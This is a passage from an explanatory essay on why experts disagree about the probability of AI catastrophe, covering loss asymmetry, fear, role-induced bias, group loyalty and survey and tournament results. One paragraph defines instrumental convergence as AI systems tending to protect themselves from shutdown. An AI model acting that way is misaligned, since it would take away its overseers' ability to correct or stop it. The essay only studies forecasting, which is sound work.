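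F(r) = 4(1 − F(r)), which gives F(r) = 4/5

If underestimating a danger is four times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the best number to report is the 80th percentile of the forecaster's uncertainty. Someone whose median is 2% and whose 80th percentile is 10% would report 10%. More generally, if underestimating is c times as bad, the best number to report is the one that the true figure has a c/(c + 1) chance of falling below.

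The table shows what this forecaster would report under other costs, assuming that their uncertainty forms a bell curve in log-odds.

| Cost of underestimating, relative to overestimating | Percentile reported | Number reported |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20th | 0.4% |
| Equal | 50th | 2% |
| 4 times | 80th | 10% |
| 9 times | 90th | 21% |
| 99 times | 99th | 69% |

All five numbers come from the same beliefs. An expert could report 0.4% if they mainly fear that a false alarm would stop useful research, or 10% if they mainly fear complacency. The gap between those reports is 3.4 in log-odds, compared with 4.7 between forecasters at 0.1% and 10%. Asymmetric loss could in principle explain much of the disagreement about AI, but the shifts in the orchard were far smaller than this gap.

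Erring on the side of caution can be sensible when a decision will depend on a single number and the listener will not ask how sure the forecaster is. Engineers rate bridges below their likely strength for a similar reason.

An estimate raised out of caution is a poor probability, however. The probability of an event is the average of the chances a person thinks possible, weighted by how plausible each one is. For this forecaster the average is about 7%, because a few high possibilities pull it well above the median of 2%. The evidence therefore justifies most of the rise from 2% to 10%, and caution adds only the last three points. With a cost ratio of 99, the estimate would be 69%, and caution would account for everything above 7%.

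Raising a probability estimate out of caution also leads the people who use it to count the harm twice. Suppose a government could prevent a loss of 100 by spending 8, and an expert who thinks the chance of the loss is 7% reports 10% to be cautious. At 7% the expected loss is 7, so the spending is not worthwhile, but at 10% it is. The government already accounts for the size of the loss when it multiplies the probability by 100, so if it uses the 10% estimate, it unknowingly accounts for that size twice.

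A forecaster who knowingly added a safety margin could report the estimate both with and without it. Harris thinks people usually add the margin without realising it. Participants who wrote in after the experiments wanted to know only how accurate they had been. In an earlier study by other researchers, people haggling over a used truck estimated the other side's price limit on forms the other side never saw. Their estimates were still biased in their own favour, and when the real limits were revealed, some decided their opponents were lying. This evidence is indirect, but if Harris is right, experts could report their beliefs honestly and still include a safety margin.

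### Expecting the worst

Some people lower their expectations because it helps them cope. In 1986 Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described defensive pessimism, a strategy in which people who have done well before set unrealistically low expectations for their next test and use the anxiety to motivate themselves to prepare. A safety researcher might likewise assume that AI will go badly because the assumption helps them keep working. Their p(doom) would then partly reflect their need for motivation.

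Bracing for bad news softens disappointment. In 2006 Kate Sweeny, Patrick Carroll and James Shepperd reviewed evidence that people often give up their optimism as possible bad news approaches. In one experiment, which Harris describes, participants believed that researchers were testing them for a medical condition. Those who expected the results immediately lost their usual optimism if the condition was severe, but severity made no difference to those who did not expect any results. Bracing probably affects forecasts of AI catastrophe less, because forecasters have no set date for learning the outcome and nobody would survive extinction to feel disappointed.

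Fear can also change how people learn. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) told 19 volunteers that they would soon give a speech on a surprise topic, on camera and in front of judges, and showed them the room. Another 16 expected only to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Both groups then did the updating task from Sharot, Korn and Dolan's 2011 study, with 40 misfortunes such as burglary.

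Volunteers who were not expecting a speech showed the usual asymmetry, learning more from good news than from bad. Among those expecting the speech the asymmetry disappeared, because they learned more from bad news than the other group did and no less from good news. They had not started out more pessimistic, since their first estimates averaged 29.8%, against 31.1% in the other group. Anxiety about the speech had therefore changed how people handled news about unrelated dangers such as burglary.

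The sample was small, and critics dispute whether this task can measure optimism. But a flaw in the task should have affected both groups, which makes the difference between them harder to dismiss. The misfortunes had probabilities between 10% and 70%, so the experiment cannot show how threat affects beliefs about very rare events.

*Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* reports a similar comparison between 65 people tested during the pandemic and 58 tested outside it. Optimistic updating was also weaker in the pandemic group, but mainly because people gave less weight to good news. A worried AI forecaster who reacted the same way would develop a new fault by discounting reassuring test results, rather than correct an old one by taking alarming results seriously.

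### When fear alarms and when it comforts

This seems to conflict with the shock and loss experiments of Engelmann and colleagues, in which people were less likely to recognise a pattern if it threatened them.

Whether people can act on a danger explains part of the conflict between these findings. Engelmann's participants could not prevent a shock, so alarm would only have distressed them. In the orchard scenario, estimates rose when the farmer could still do something. The fearful Americans in the terrorism study also planned more precautions. But people awaiting medical results became less optimistic even though they could not change the results. The falling bomb scenario did not produce comforting estimates either, although it offered no chance to act, perhaps because an imaginary bomb does not frighten people enough to make them want comfort.

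*Does the Coronavirus Epidemic Take Advantage of Human Optimism Bias?*, an opinion article from early in the pandemic, suggests that people hold comforting beliefs about distant and ambiguous threats but give them up when a threat becomes immediate. The medical test and the dreaded speech fit that idea. But people facing electric shocks deceived themselves even though the shocks came within eight seconds, so how soon the outcome arrives cannot be the deciding factor on its own.

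Ambiguity affects how far an estimate can move more than which way it moves. Engelmann's participants thought more wishfully when the patterns were hard to read. Caution also shifts an estimate more when the forecaster is uncertain, since the 20th and 80th percentiles are nearly the same for someone who knows the risk almost exactly. The evidence on AI is ambiguous, so it should allow errors toward both optimism and pessimism.

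People's estimates of danger may depend as much on what they think they are being asked for as on whether they can act. Engelmann's participants earned money for accuracy and advised nobody. In Harris's experiment, the people who judged the risk of poison with a fence in mind were helping a worried father, and some may have given him a warning rather than an estimate. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the version with the fence introduced both a possible action and a request for advice. Varying them independently, with a threat that people feared, would help to show how much each one matters.

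Fear seems most likely to raise an estimate when someone can still act on it and the forecaster feels responsible for warning them, and to lower it when the forecaster is anxious and can do nothing. A researcher testifying to a legislature about AI is in much the same position as the farmer's adviser. An engineer who believes that nobody can stop the race to build AI is closer to the person waiting for a shock, and may find a low estimate comforting. This is a conjecture from experiments on apples and electric shocks, and it would not hold for everyone. Coxon complained that senior people at AI companies sound calmer in public than in private, which makes sense if they think a public false alarm would harm them more than a missed warning.

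### Dread or a vivid story

Frightening scenarios are usually vivid, and vividness can raise an estimate of danger even without fear. A story about an AI that copies itself to other computers, builds a virus and kills everyone cannot be more probable than the claim that AI kills everyone, because every added detail is another thing that has to happen. Yet people often judge the detailed version more likely. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with the United States than a similar group gave to a break in relations when no invasion was mentioned.

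Two of the fear experiments help separate the effect of fear from that of vividness. Garrett and colleagues asked participants how vividly they could imagine each misfortune, and the effect of threat remained after they adjusted for vividness. In the orchard experiment, estimates differed between people who had all read about the poison, which vividness cannot easily explain, although it might explain the original result because a poisoned child is a more gripping image than a sour apple. A direct test for AI would compare detailed stories of catastrophe with equally detailed stories of success. Vividness should raise the estimates for both outcomes, while dread should raise only those for catastrophe.

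A lack of vivid examples may also make people too calm. Yudkowsky (2008), one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, suggested that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

Dread can also affect a decision without changing the probability behind it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that people facing a fearsome risk neglect how likely it is and exaggerate the benefits of preventing it. Such a person might demand the same restrictions on AI whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 10%. Their p(doom) could be sound, and dread would affect only how much they would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

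## How employers, assigned roles and group loyalty shift expert judgment

Experts on AI catastrophe have employers, colleagues and opponents, any of whom can lead them to take a side. The allegiance effect is a shift in an expert's judgment toward the side that employs or retains them. It is hard to isolate in ordinary working life because people choose jobs partly for what they already believe. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. Several experimenters have avoided this self-selection by assigning sides at random.

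### Sides handed out at random

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, led practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to believe they were working for one side of a legal case. The researchers offered them free training in two tools for judging how dangerous an offender is, in return for some paid work later. Three weeks after the training, 108 experts came back to score the files of sex offenders whom a state supposedly wanted to detain beyond their sentences. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer told half the experts that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, talked up the case for 15 minutes and left. Everyone then scored the same files, at $100 each, and only four people guessed that they were being deceived.

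The prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher than the defence's experts did on a 40-point psychopathy checklist. Murrie and colleagues also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a court might. The prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of these pairs, but ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. The gap between the two sides was smaller on the second tool, an actuarial scale that requires less judgment from the scorer. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

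Neither experience nor attitude toward sex offenders predicted how far an expert's scores leaned toward the side that retained them. Some experts showed no lean, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to the effect, public employees named private practitioners, and older and younger experts named each other.

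Competitive debating tournaments routinely assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments, on 19 motions such as whether to regret free movement within the European Union. Debaters learned the motion and their side, then prepared for 15 minutes. Before the debate began, they estimated the probability of factual claims that would help one side or the other, and could win money for accurate answers. Those arguing for the motion rated the facts that supported it 7.2 percentage points more likely than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that the side arguing for the motion would win in the other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

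An hour of hearing opposing arguments hardly changed the gap between the two sides on factual claims. It was still about 5 points after the debate, and most of it remained the next day. Debaters did learn from each other, since they could list more opposing arguments afterwards than before. Unlike the gap between the two sides, the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters on the same facts shrank, from 4.6 points to 1.4, perhaps because many had just argued against their own politics.

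Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no reliable difference. On factual claims, more experienced debaters showed a bias of about 4 points, compared with 10 for less experienced ones, but the two groups were equally biased when they predicted winners.

Mock lawsuits have produced larger gaps. In a case that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their collaborators used for several years, a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Students learn which party they represent, read the evidence and guess what a judge awarded after reading the same file. *Crowd sourcing and data analytics* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018) reports that in an early experiment with 160 students, those representing the plaintiff expected $38,953 on average and those representing the defendant expected $24,426. The judge awarded $30,560, so each group's average guess favoured its own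 side. Schwardmann and colleagues put the gap at 0.83 standard deviations.

The timing of the role matters too. In a 1995 version, the two sides' guesses of the judge's award differed much less when students learned their role only after reading the file. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of the information. If so, someone who joins an AI company before studying the risks is more prone to the bias than someone who studies them first. The result needs some caution, because when Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, they found the same pattern but the effect on guesses fell from 0.93 standard deviations to 0.39. Learning the role early also made settlements rarer, as in the original, but this effect was so much smaller that their Bayesian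 analysis favoured no effect.

### A role without a motive

In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2019), 391 law students acted as counsel or judge in a mock Supreme Court argument and then predicted the real outcome. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. It isn't obvious that these students wanted to believe in their side, since most had held their role for 40 minutes or less. In two of the six classes, half the students were reminded before predicting that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect.

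The 30-point gap is in yes-or-no predictions, and the experiments with marked cards showed that these can differ far more than the probabilities behind them.

Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because earlier experiments had found that the bias persists after the role ends, when people no longer have a reason to favour a side. Preparing a case leaves people with more arguments for their own side. In Schwardmann and colleagues' study, 57% of the arguments that debaters could list before speaking supported their own side, and this imbalance explained part of their bias. The debaters seem to have treated the arguments they had gathered as representative of all the arguments.

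Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, found something similar with 98 business students and the motorcycle case. Half of the students had to write down the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was $21,783 without this exercise and $4,676 with it. A short list of weaknesses should not have narrowed the gap this much if the students had badly wanted to believe in their case. In earlier work, telling students about the bias had no effect, because they expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves.

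The same thing could happen to AI researchers who have no stake in the answer. An engineer who spends every day assembling reasons why a model is safe to release will remember many of them, just as a safety researcher who spends every day inventing ways for a model to escape control will remember many of those. Each could honestly estimate the probability of catastrophe but base the estimate on a skewed set of considerations.

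### How reliable and how large the effect is

Attempts to create an allegiance effect don't always succeed. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to act as expert witnesses and judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. A letter and a phone summary told them whether they were engaged by the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, those working for the alleged victim's lawyer rated the allegation at about 27 on average and those working for the defence at about 20, but the difference among the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance. An allegiance effect did appear in the evidence participants picked out as most important, where the defence's experts leaned further toward facts that undermined the allegation.

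The study had fewer participants than the 206 its designers first planned, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. But Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier teams who used the same case materials and letters, only one of which found an allegiance effect. The forensic experts' 15-minute briefing, with a real lawyer and real pay, may have been more convincing than a letter on a screen.

In log-odds, the debaters' 7-point gap on factual claims is about 0.3, since most of their probabilities were near the middle of the scale. The gap between 27% and 20% is about 0.4. Each of these gaps, like the effect in the darts game, would account for less than a tenth of the gap between AI forecasters at 0.1% and 10%.

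Years of loyalty to an employer might bias judgment more than 15 minutes of loyalty to one side of a debate, but the little evidence available does not show the bias growing with time. Spamann's first class received their roles five days in advance, and the two sides' predictions differed by 29 points, almost the same as in classes that received them just before the exercise. However, that class also read different materials, and five days is much shorter than a decade at one company.

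### Experts at work

Surveys of working experts cover those longer periods, but they can only show a correlation between experts' opinions and their employers. In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic reported that American toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* found the same contrast between industry and universities among British toxicologists, who also disagreed considerably about whether a chemical was toxic when they read the same summaries of animal studies. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that Canadian toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their employer, gender and general view of the world. Employers cannot explain the link with gender, so something else was also related to these judgments.

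Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found a similar split over nuclear waste in a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers, reported in 1993. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear power and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Within each field, people at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked for federal bodies or private laboratories, or as business consultants. Discipline may matter because biologists have studied what radiation does to living tissue, while engineers have studied how containers fail. Computer scientists, economists and biologists could disagree about AI for equally legitimate reasons.

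Allegiance can also affect how experts describe a risk they agree on. American evaluators use the actuarial scale from Murrie's experiment to report how often offenders with a given score reoffend. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* found that evaluators who usually worked for the defence favoured five-year reoffending rates, while those who usually worked for the prosecution favoured ten-year rates. Both figures can be accurate, and an AI expert can likewise choose to quote a chance of extinction "this decade" or "this century".

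Lawyers' forecasts, unlike forecasts of extinction, can be checked within a year or so. In a study described by Chao and colleagues, 481 American litigators named their minimum goal in a pending case and estimated their probability of achieving it. The median estimate was 70%, but only 56% met their goal. That is an error of about 0.6 in log-odds, twice the gap between the debaters. The error may reflect ordinary overconfidence as well as loyalty to a client, and the study had no neutral lawyers for comparison.

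### The space shuttle

A much larger disagreement came to light after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers the low ones. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times and NASA lost two, or about 1 in 68 flights.

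Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The outsider gave the highest estimate, and the people who had to defend the programme gave the lowest. Estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 differ by 6.9 in log-odds, which is more than twenty times the gap between the debaters and well above the 4.7 between AI forecasters at 0.1% and 10%. So people in one organisation can disagree about the same machine by more than many AI experts disagree with each other.

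Feynman could not tell how much of this was bias. He suggested that the managers either gave the figure of 1 in 100,000 to reassure the government and keep the money coming, without believing it, or sincerely believed it because they had lost touch with their own engineers. Even if they believed it, the reason might have been ignorance rather than wishful thinking, since many managers lacked the engineers' first-hand knowledge of worn seals and cracked turbine blades.

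The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold, and their vice-president, Robert Lund, agreed. During a break in the discussion, a senior executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then supported the launch. He had learned nothing new about the rockets in the meantime, so his reversal is hard to attribute to different information. However, he changed a recommendation, and nobody recorded whether his estimate of the danger also changed.

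### Loyalty to a group

People can also reason on behalf of a group that does not pay them. In identity-protective reasoning, people weigh evidence in a way that protects their standing in a group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has argued that this makes sense for the individual, because an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but they can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects.

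Kahan drew a surprising prediction from this. If people use their reasoning to protect their standing, those who reason best should be the most divided. He and three colleagues tested it on 1,111 American adults, in a study that they first circulated in 2013. Some participants saw data on whether a skin cream cured a rash. Others saw the same numbers presented as data on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime, as in this version:

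| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) and in 84% of those without one (107 of 128), so cities with a ban did worse. A reader who looked only at the largest number in the table, 223, could wrongly conclude that the ban worked. Another version swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer.

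People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem whichever answer was right, but on the handgun problem they did much better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Among highly numerate participants, those whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right than those whose side the data contradicted. Among the less numerate, the difference was 25 points. Kahan argues that numerate people used their skill when they disliked the obvious answer but not when they liked it.

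That would be a problem for AI forecasting, since the researchers and forecasters who disagree about catastrophe are nearly all highly numerate, but the result has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues ran a preregistered replication in 2021 and did not find convincing support for the claim that numeracy makes the bias worse. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested five political issues on a large, nationally representative sample of Americans and found that more numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not the answer suited their politics.

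Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found that people were more accurate when the answer suited their side, even after accounting for their prior beliefs. The simpler claim that group loyalty affects how people read evidence has therefore held up better than the claim that the effect is strongest in clever people. Researchers also dispute whether such experiments measure a motive at all.

### Pressures on those who forecast AI catastrophe

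Nobody has randomly assigned AI researchers to employers, and no experiment has measured an allegiance effect in forecasts of AI catastrophe. Estimates differ between groups, but the idea that outside pressures might explain the differences is still a hypothesis. Most groups face some pressure to raise their estimates and some to lower them.

Researchers at an AI company may own shares in it, and they work with people who chose the same career. Both are reasons to hope that the danger is small, and years of handling models that mostly behave well could also make researchers feel safe. But at a company that presents safety as its mission, the mission matters only if AI is dangerous, and it justifies building AI only if careful people can control the danger. An employee who wanted to feel right about working there would therefore find an estimate of 0.01% awkward, and one of 90% even more awkward.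 Amodei's range of 10% to 25% avoids both problems, but an unbiased reading of the evidence might also produce that range.

The careers of safety researchers outside the companies, and of staff at the foundations that fund them, depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Many of their friends belong to the same community. Those who gave warnings long before the public was interested would lose some of their reputation for foresight if AI turned out to be harmless. All of this favours high estimates. But a grant application has to promise that research can help, which is difficult for someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain. Funders also want to believe that their money makes a difference. A researcher who hopes to persuade ministers may state a lower number to avoid sounding like a crank, though this wouldn't change the researcher's private estimate unless they came to believe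 the lower number.

Academics who doubt warnings of AI catastrophe have a stake in the standing of their own fields. A linguist or cognitive scientist who has argued for years that language models do not understand anything would find it uncomfortable to concede that such models could take control from humanity. Researchers who study present-day harms, such as biased hiring software, compete with those who study extinction risk for attention and grants. Academics known for deflating hype have a reputation to protect, just as those known for foresight do. Some academics have reasons to lean toward pessimism, because a frightening estimate brings invitations to speak and strengthens the case for restraining companies that can outspend any university.

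Most superforecasters don't have jobs that depend on how dangerous AI is, but they may have a professional habit of giving low probabilities. Many tournament questions are about whether something dramatic will happen within a year or two. It usually doesn't, so people who start with a low estimate and revise it slowly tend to score well. They could carry that habit over to AI without wanting any particular answer. Pride could reinforce it, since a forecaster admired for restraint may feel that a 30% estimate of catastrophe would look naive to other forecasters. But a forecaster who has already been embarrassed by underestimating recent AI progress might, to avoid repeating the mistake, raise their estimate too far.

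## What surveys and tournaments show about forecasts of AI catastrophe

Hope, dread and group loyalty should each produce a different pattern in a large set of forecasts. People who judge by hope should underestimate whatever they fear, or place it far in the future if they cannot deny it. People who judge by dread should overestimate dangers of every size. If people judge by loyalty, their estimates should depend on their employer, profession and friends, and should barely change when opponents argue well. Surveys and tournaments have now collected enough forecasts about AI for researchers to look for these patterns. But forecasters chose their own careers and friends, so a pattern that fits one of these accounts is only suggestive evidence for it.

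### The expert panel in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of the same name. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs the panel and asks the same people questions about AI in successive waves. Participants include computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

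The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The definition excludes a permanent loss of human control without mass deaths. Panellists answered separately for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

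| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2100, the experts' odds of catastrophe are 5.4 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, a difference of 1.7 in log-odds. The same experts considered both scenarios, so their employers, friends and fears cannot account for the difference. Two people who agreed about everything except the speed of progress could honestly disagree about the odds by a factor of five. In log-odds, that is more than five times the gap that opened between debaters when they took sides. Wishful thinking could still affect a forecast by making slow progress seem more likely than it is.

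In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. Hope might lead people to expect those rules in time, and fear might lead them to expect that warnings will be ignored, but someone with no feelings on the matter could find past examples of either outcome.

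The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage in a single event before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. The public's estimate was the lowest, but it would probably have been the highest if dread were the main influence, because the public has the least technical knowledge to set against their feelings.

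Superforecasters also do not give low probabilities to every alarming event. They may start from how often similar events have happened. Accidents that kill 50 people are common, and 24 years is a long time for one involving AI to occur, whereas no disaster in modern times has killed a tenth of humanity within five years. This habit would explain both their 70% estimate here and their very low estimates of extinction in earlier studies.

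### Surveys of AI researchers

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. This preference doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because one researcher might want a pause over a 1% chance of extinction and another over lost jobs.

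The standard source for researchers' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe is still a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who leads these surveys, ran another in 2024. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) described its results as "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not published them by June 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared the answers of 241 language models with human researchers' answers from the 2023 survey.

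AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. It randomly assigned them one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% whether the question covered any future advances in AI or only the next 100 years. The median was 10% when the question specified that humans would be unable to control advanced AI systems.

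These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one way AI advances could destroy humanity and so cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same hopes, fears and employers. The more likely explanation for the difference is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. The difference is about 0.75 in log-odds, roughly twice the effect of taking sides in a debate or a game of darts.

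Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in the 2023 survey differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question described machines that can do human work or the full automation of labour. A gap between two surveys may therefore come from their wording, so it makes sense to compare the questions before attributing the gap to motive.

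The 5% figure also predates the current commercial boom in AI. Grace reports that the median for extinction or a similarly bad outcome has been at least 5% in every published round since 2016. In 2016, AI companies had few products that warnings of extinction could help sell, so a sales pitch is a poor explanation for the number.

### Who answers the surveys

Critics suspect that worried people are more likely to take part in surveys about AI risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought their framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, regretted taking part.

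*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection can matter. Before the event, an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. The mean among researchers in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, well above their median of 5% because a minority gave very high numbers.

Grace argues that enthusiasts did not produce the median answer of 5%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who began the survey reached its last page. Only about 10% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impact of machines smarter than humans. The median was also 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. They have no reputation for foresight to protect and probably few friends in the AI safety movement, so loyalty to it cannot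 explain their answers.

That comparison does not show whether scornful researchers stayed away, as Dietterich did. According to Grace, about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have put the risk at zero, including them would move the median to the answer now at about the 41st percentile. The answer at the 45th percentile is still 5%, so even this extreme assumption would probably not lower the median much. The researchers who never opened the survey are a larger unknown, though few of them can have known that it would ask about extinction.

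Some known gaps in participation bias the results in the opposite direction. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond than average, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women were also less likely to respond, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad.

If loyalty lowered estimates, they would be lower in industry than in universities. Grace reports a median of at least 5% in both. This rules out a consensus in industry that the danger is negligible, but the two groups could still differ by a smaller amount. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that people who choose a career in AI may also be unusually optimistic about what it can do. That optimism need not make them less worried, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful has more reason to fear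 it.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, used their answers to an open question about what worried them most to argue that the existential threat is not a leading concern. Grace, whose own AI Impacts survey competes with this one, points out that only 4% of those invited responded, compared with 15% for hers. The two surveys' results need not conflict, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

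The 5% may also not be meant literally. Someone who has hardly considered the question may say 5% to mean "unlikely but possible", and people asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" have given far lower estimates. Grace doubts that this explains the result, since someone expressing a tiny probability as a whole percentage would choose 0% or 1%.

### Concern and familiarity

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked whether people who dismiss the danger know the arguments for it. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew various technical ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field did not ask them for a probability of catastrophe.

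The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to use some of the same means, such as protecting themselves from shutdown. Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated.

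| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If loyalty shaped these judgments, safety researchers would be the most worried and industry staff the least. The first row fits this pattern, but in the other two, people in industry were slightly less dismissive than academics, which an employer's influence would not explain. Loyalty could explain the large gap between safety researchers and everyone else, but the gap could also exist simply because people who fear AI go into safety research and then read about it.

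The groups are too small to support much more than that. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to. Their average ratings on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements. The response rate was 10%, so self-selection could easily have skewed the sample too.

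In the much larger AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than other people's. If knowing the arguments by itself made a large difference, that gap should have been wider. But Field measured familiarity with particular ideas, and a person can think about the effects of AI for years without encountering instrumental convergence.

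### The tournament of 2022

Surveys take minutes to complete and don't pay respondents for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, was more demanding. Its 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and could win money for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others.

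The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.1% and 12%. The specialists' 12% is close to the 10% that experts on the 2026 panel gave when assuming rapid progress, although the earlier forecasters were not asked to assume any particular pace.

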